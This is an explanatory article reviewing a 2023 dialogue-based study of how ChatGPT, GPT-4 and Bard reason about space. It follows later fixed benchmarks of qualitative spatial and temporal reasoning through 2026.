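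In the second problem, a green toy car disappears behind a sofa and a car comes out on the other side (13.1). Chat GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the green car had passed behind the sofa. When the questioner revealed that the car on the right was red (13.2), the model said there were two cars, which is surely the best explanation. It added that the green car might have hidden the red one at the start, or that the red one might have entered the room later. The researchers marked both the answer and the explanation wrong because of these additions. That seems harsh, as GPT-4 got full marks for the same two-car explanation.

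### The scores

The summary table in the transcript file has 47 rows for the 49 prompts, since two rows combine a question with the "why" that followed it. Counting only full marks, and taking the first mark where the researchers gave two, the results are:

| System | Rows asked | Right answers | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat GPT-3.5 | 47 | 19 | 14 |
| Playground GPT-3.5 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
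| Chat GPT-4 | 43 | 30 | 30 |
| Playground GPT-4 | 43 | 30 | 22 |
| Bard | 45 | 30 | 17 |

The missing questions hardly affect the comparison. On the 43 rows that all five systems answered, chat GPT-3.5 got 17 right, playground GPT-3.5 got 19, the two versions of GPT-4 got 30 each, and Bard got 29. Chat GPT-3.5's mistakes shaped many of the questions, which is a bigger problem.

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the simple relations. Both versions of GPT-4 correctly answered every question about parthood, left and right, and rotation, as well as those about the larger circle, the trophy, the anchor chain's ends, the missing keys and the red car. They had six wrong answers in common: the description of M, the bookcase, the handle's orientation, both school bag questions with "bottom", and a child's shape sorter.

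All five systems got the shape sorter question (5.3) wrong. The toy has holes in the shape of a plus, a circle, a triangle and a square, and the questioner specified that each of these could fit exactly within the circle. Every shape should therefore pass through the round hole as well as its own. GPT-4 matched each shape to its own hole, and the chat version added that this helps children learn about shapes. GPT-4 seems to have described how such toys normally work and ignored the specified sizes. Chat GPT-3.5 came closer, stating that all the shapes fit through the circle, but in the next sentence it said that each fits only through its own hole. Bard said the triangle was too large for any hole, including the triangular one, an error that the question's clumsy wording hardly excuses.

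Bard's 30 right answers are surprising, because the introduction to the transcript file calls its results "much worse" than those of the ChatGPT versions. Bard's weak explanations account for much of the discrepancy. For instance, it advised against the conical handle, saying that a blunt cone is "a sharp, pointed object". It also correctly said that the last link in a chain connects to exactly one other link, but its reason was that the chain is a loop and the last link joins the first. Playground GPT-4's 22 right explanations don't indicate a similar weakness, since it often gave a short answer without an explanation.

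### Marks that don't fit the replies

Some of Bard's marks are also too generous. On question 8.2 it answered "Tom" and got full marks for the answer, whereas both versions of GPT-4 got a cross for the same answer. On 1.3 it correctly said that f contains h, but then said that f is inside h, and still got full marks for answer and explanation. On 11.1 it got full marks for joining the links with pins or rivets, although the question allowed no parts except loops. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had added that restriction because chat GPT-3.5 had talked about pins and rivets in an earlier conversation.

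The marks for the handle's orientation (10.3) are harder to understand. Chat GPT-3.5 put the base next to the drawer and was marked right, or alternatively half right. GPT-4 gave the same answer but was marked wrong. Bard put the base away from the drawer and was also marked wrong. GPT-4's explanation was rightly marked wrong, but its answer should have received the same mark as GPT-3.5's.

Some marking errors favour GPT-3.5 and others count against it. Chat GPT-3.5 got a cross at 1.1 for saying that x and z need not be spatially related, but a tick or a half at 1.2 for saying the same of u and w. Playground GPT-3.5 drew the right conclusion in all four parthood questions but received only half marks, perhaps because it used the word "subset". Full marks there would raise its total from 19 to 23, and removing Bard's three doubtful ticks would reduce Bard's total to 27. With these changes,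 both versions of GPT-3.5 would still be behind GPT-4.

Two other mistakes look like copying errors. The transcript file prints chat GPT-4's reply to 1.4 under 1.3, so nobody can check the mark for 1.3. The preprint's version of the summary table also appears to swap the labels of the two GPT-4 columns. It lists playground GPT-4 as solving the square-in-the-circle problem, but the transcripts show that chat GPT-4 solved it. The questions about the short string and the moving chain show the same reversal. Both versions of GPT-4 have 30 right answers, so the swap doesn't affect those totals, but a reader of the preprint would wrongly conclude that playground GPT-4 gave the better explanations.

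### How the authors interpreted the results

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo observe that the systems always gave an answer, but were often wrong or revealed basic misunderstandings. Their statement that "most answers are incorrect" is true of GPT-3.5, which they feature, but not of the five systems together. They marked 128 of the 222 answers (58%) as fully right.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo think fluent text easily takes people in, and mention the early chatbot Eliza, whose users credited it with far more understanding than it had. They also quote a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, any coherence in the text comes from the reader.

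The dialogues do show that fluent text can hide a lack of understanding. Chat GPT-3.5's account of anchor chains is long, confident and full of sensible remarks about corrosion and waves, but it describes a loop with two ends. The claim about parrots is harder to support with these results. GPT-4 was also trained to predict the next word but avoided many of GPT-3.5's mistakes, so that kind of training alone can't explain them. GPT-4's right answers don't prove that it reasoned, though, since some of the problems had been on the web for years.

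In April 2023, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo considered it an open question whether real reasoning could emerge from training on huge amounts of text. They saw "certain progress" in the newer models, and took the remaining failures as a reason to test more powerful systems in the same way.

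## How the paper was received and what later tests found

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo seem to have published the paper only as a preprint. The transcript file mentions a submission to KR 2023, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning. Leeds added the paper to its repository in March 2024 and lists it as a preprint that may not have had formal peer review.

At least one outside group has cited the paper for its findings rather than its method. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, cite it among several studies as evidence that even strong models often make elementary mistakes about space. To reduce such mistakes, they convert a written description of a scene into a grid before the model answers, which improved performance on one benchmark by up to 42%. Discussion of the dialogue method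 and published rebuttals are both hard to find.

The word "dialectical" does appear elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of ways to evaluate reasoning, has a category called "dialectic evaluation" that includes challenging a model's earlier answer in conversation, which is close to what Cohn and Hernández-Orallo did. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025), the word refers instead to setting out a position and an opposing view and then combining them. When tested this way, DeepSeek's R1 often ended with a synthesis that repeated the first position or scored up to 30 points out of 100 lower than it. Dialectic is an old word for reasoning through argument, so the shared name is no evidence that the preprint influenced either work.

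### Replacing the human questioner

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo thought that a human questioner made the results more reliable but the method expensive. As a compromise, they suggested storing a tree of prompts in advance. A program would ask the first question, classify the reply and follow the matching branch to the next question. Multiple-choice answers would limit the number of branches but bring back the weaknesses the pair wanted to avoid. They left the automatic generation of such trees for future work, and expected that a thorough evaluation would still need people as well as programs.

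They also warned that replies are very hard to anticipate, and some arithmetic shows how quickly the work grows. Suppose the tester allows for three kinds of reply to each prompt. A conversation of six prompts, like the one about the bookcase, then needs

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 prompts.

Even a tree of that size helps only if someone has foreseen the reply. Probably no one would have written a branch for a reply that describes a chain whose last link is in the middle.

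A program that chooses questions as it goes doesn't need a stored tree. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes one that looks for errors in AI assistants for meetings. After each round, it uses an evaluator's feedback to learn which kinds of question tend to cause failures, and concentrates on those. With three models and 20 meeting transcripts, it found 2.5 times as many failures as random questioning did, which gives some idea of how far a search for failures can overstate a model's error rate. The aim is the same as in the 2023 paper, but the questions found by the search now form a fixed benchmark of 3,009 items.

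### From dialogues to complete tables

Later in 2023, Cohn moved towards fixed tests. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (Cohn, 2023), he asked about every composition in a single system of eight relations, except those involving two regions that coincide, which he considered trivial. He chose ChatGPT-4 because GPT-4 had done best in the dialogues. He still tested it through conversation, defining the relations and then asking 49 questions in one session, but he had settled the questions beforehand.

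In the first question, x is disconnected from y and y from z. All eight relations between x and z remain possible, but ChatGPT-4 allowed only two, disconnected and touching. It got 11 of the 49 compositions completely right. Cohn also scored each relation separately, giving credit when the model correctly included it or left it out, and ChatGPT-4 scored 72% on this measure. A model that named no relations at all would have scored 55%, because most of the 392 possible entries in the table are relations that don't hold.

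Cohn repeated the test with an X in front of each relation's name to see whether ChatGPT-4 was relying on training text about RCC-8. The score fell to 67%, but he couldn't tell whether the new names or chance caused the drop. The new names also did little to disguise the originals. When he mistyped one, the model suggested the name he had meant.

Cohn also compared ChatGPT-4's answers with people's, a comparison missing from the earlier dialogues. In a 2007 experiment, German and Mongolian speakers had named the relation they preferred when several were possible. ChatGPT-4 gave the most common human choice in 20 of 49 cases and an impossible relation in seven. But people sometimes picked impossible relations too, and the experiment had been designed for another purpose.

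Cohn expected language models to keep struggling with more complex spatial reasoning, "at least for the foreseeable future". Cohn and Blackwell repeated the forecast in November 2024.

### Compass directions

The 2023 preprint announced a companion study of compass directions, and Cohn and Robert Blackwell published a test of them in 2024. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, then ran it on newer models. The questions are about someone moving along a road or around a lake, a park or an island. If you are on the east shore of a lake, the lake is to your west, but on the east shore of an island the sea is to your east. A program generated the questions from six templates, with eight directions, two options for a second direction, ten ways of travelling and six grammatical persons:

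6 × 8 × 2 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions.

Many of these variations, like the rowboat in McCarthy's puzzle, should make no difference. How a person travels doesn't change where a lake is, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the person was walking or hiking and worst when the person was unicycling, racing or driving. It was also less accurate with "she is" than with "he is". A few dozen prompts would not have been enough to find these patterns. However, the instructions were to give only the direction and ended with "No yapping", so there were no explanations to examine.

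The best accuracy in 2024 was 0.60, by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 0.92. Guessing would give 0.125.

GPT-4.5 had the strangest results. It answered every question from five of the templates correctly and every question about the road incorrectly. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that OpenAI had trained it on their test. That could explain the perfect scores, but a model trained on the test should have answered the road questions correctly too. Its answer was usually the direction of the road itself, which was off by 90 degrees, so it may have consistently misread the question. The researchers admit that the road template could be better worded.

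### Nine systems of relations

In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) extended the RCC-8 study's approach to nine systems of relations, six about space and three about time. Of the 1,806 questions, 1,602 are about composition. The rest are about a relation's converse (if x contains y, then y is inside x) or the relations that could come next if the objects moved or changed shape gradually. Each question starts a new chat, and an answer counts as wrong if it omits even one possible relation or adds a wrong one.

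The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.06. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0.92 with its reasoning effort set to high. Much of the gain seems to come from working through intermediate steps. GPT-5 generated an average of 4,149 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and scored 0.90. Its successor GPT-5.1, which adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically, generated only 24 and scored 0.22. With its default settings, GPT-5.2 generated 1,845 tokens and scored 0.89.

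Several of the 2023 questions have close counterparts in this benchmark. The question about parts of parts, which chat GPT-3.5 failed at prompt 1.1, appears as the composition of "proper part" with itself: if x is a proper part of y, and y is a proper part of z, how is x related to z? Only four models got it wrong: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the very small Gemma 3 1B. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that x and z might be separate, partially overlapping or equal, but the only correct answer is that x is a proper part of z.

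In Prompt 4.1, e is left of f and g is above f, which corresponds to composing "west" with "south". Bard and both versions of GPT-3.5 failed this prompt in 2023. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 compass questions in QSTRBench correctly, so they must have got this composition right.

One of the systems combines the order of time intervals with their lengths. In 174 answers, models used a relation that doesn't exist in that system, in which one interval falls within another but lasts longer. This error resembles the large circle that was supposed to fit inside a small one. GPT-5.1 made the interval error 27 times, and GPT-5.2 never did.

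These results count against Cohn's forecast, at least for RCC-8. QSTRBench includes all 64 RCC-8 compositions, and when Cohn and Blackwell tested GPT-5 on each one three times, it got 191 out of 192 right. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, less than two years after Cohn made the forecast and nine months after he and Blackwell repeated it. The comparison with ChatGPT-4's 11 out of 49 isn't exact, because the newer test includes the compositions with coinciding regions and starts a new chat for each question. But those differences can't explain a gap this large.

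Many models had trouble with the compositions that Cohn had left out as trivial, in which x coincides with y and so has the same relation to z as y does. Only five of the 33 model configurations answered every such question correctly across the nine systems, and two of those five were GPT-5.2 at different settings.

The forecast fits the results better for RCC-22, an extension of RCC-8 with 22 relations that takes account of hollows. The extra relations describe cases such as a marble in a cup, which is inside the cup without being part of it. This everyday sense of "in" had come up in the dialogues, as with the car in the garage. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 got 78% of the RCC-22 questions right, but it got only 67% of them right in all three repeats.

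Cohn and Blackwell take this inconsistency as a possible sign of guessing. Given the two figures, guessing seems to be only part of the explanation. If every question had an equal and independent 78% chance of being answered correctly in each run, only about 47% would have been right all three times. So the model answers most of the questions reliably, gets some wrong every time, including certain groups of compositions, and answers the rest inconsistently.

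It is harder to tell how much the models recalled from the literature on these systems. Cohn and Blackwell tested this with o1. When they swapped the names of the RCC-8 relations, so that "disconnected" meant partial overlap, for instance, o1 still scored 0.80. A model that only recited the published table would have failed. When they removed the definitions, it scored 0.81, so it had clearly also learned about RCC-8 in training. Its score fell to 0.53 when the relations had made-up names and the only explanation was a diagram made of text characters.

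### What the fixed tests gain and lose

In 2023 Cohn and Hernández-Orallo argued against static benchmarks, but Cohn has since helped build several. These benchmarks fix some of the worst problems with the dialogues. Every model gets the same questions, and the correct answers come from published tables, mostly through existing software, so marking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For some models, three repeats show whether a right answer was luck. Cohn and Blackwell also publish every question and reply, as Burnell and colleagues recommended.

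However, a test can cover a small system of relations completely without covering common sense. QSTRBench has no questions about gardeners, drawer handles or missing car keys. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that they used only one wording for each way of describing a system, and that they favoured well-known systems, which models are more likely to have seen in training. They also point out that existing symbolic software would answer every question correctly if someone translated the questions into its notation. A language model with a perfect score would therefore be doing what a much simpler program can already do, although that program can't read ordinary English.

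The fixed tests also leave out follow-up questions. Cohn and Blackwell look at some of the models' reasoning and its length, but a right answer gets full marks however the model reached it. Because each question is asked in a separate chat, the tests can't reveal contradictions that emerge over a conversation, like GPT-3.5's claims about the anchor chain.

Such contradictions still occurred in 2026. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) examines questions that a model answered correctly in isolation but incorrectly within a dialogue. Four of the models, including DeepSeek V3.2, often gave an answer before explaining it. Sometimes the explanation led to a different answer, and the model usually didn't acknowledge the discrepancy. Playground GPT-4 had done the same with the square and the circle in 2023.

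Dialogues and benchmarks may work best one after the other. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), research on such failures typically begins with simple, intuitive tests that reveal glaring mistakes. The dialogues were tests of this kind. They led Cohn to questions about composition, and the later benchmarks showed how common the mistakes were and which models had stopped making them. Cohn's tests include no comparable follow-up for the problems about handles and chains, where the dialogues were most revealing.

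### Spatial reasoning in late 2026

The newest model in QSTRBench dates from December 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. These would probably score above 0.92, though a newer model can do far worse if it doesn't spend time reasoning, as happened with GPT-5.1. Long chains of inference may also be a weakness. Cohn and Blackwell report that every model they tried on DecompSR, a test of directions with up to 100 steps that Cohn helped create, became less accurate as the number of steps increased.

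Tests with images also depend on how well a model reads the picture, so a model can fail them for reasons other than poor spatial reasoning. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, gave models many of their tasks both as images and as arrays of text characters. The strongest models were near chance on mental rotation but did much better on some tests of attention and memory, especially in text. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (March 2026), models still failed even with a tool that could draw and rotate three-dimensional objects for them. Progress on image tests has also been fast, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since matched the human score on one of them, Blueprint-Bench 2.

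Questions about viewpoint have been particularly hard in text tests. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, wrote descriptions of household scenes and asked 13 models about them. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple facts right, but only about 23% of the questions that required imagining a different viewpoint or working out directions across the scene. Prompting DeepSeek to reason step by step instead of answering directly raised its score on the viewpoint questions by 32 percentage points. The researchers left models trained for long reasoning to future work.

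Pan and colleagues also gave the test to a small group of people, who scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. They attribute this to the limits of working memory when a scene is described only in words. Most people are supposed to share common sense, so a model's failure on questions that nobody in the group could answer isn't evidence that it lacks common sense. The questions may still be a good test of spatial reasoning.
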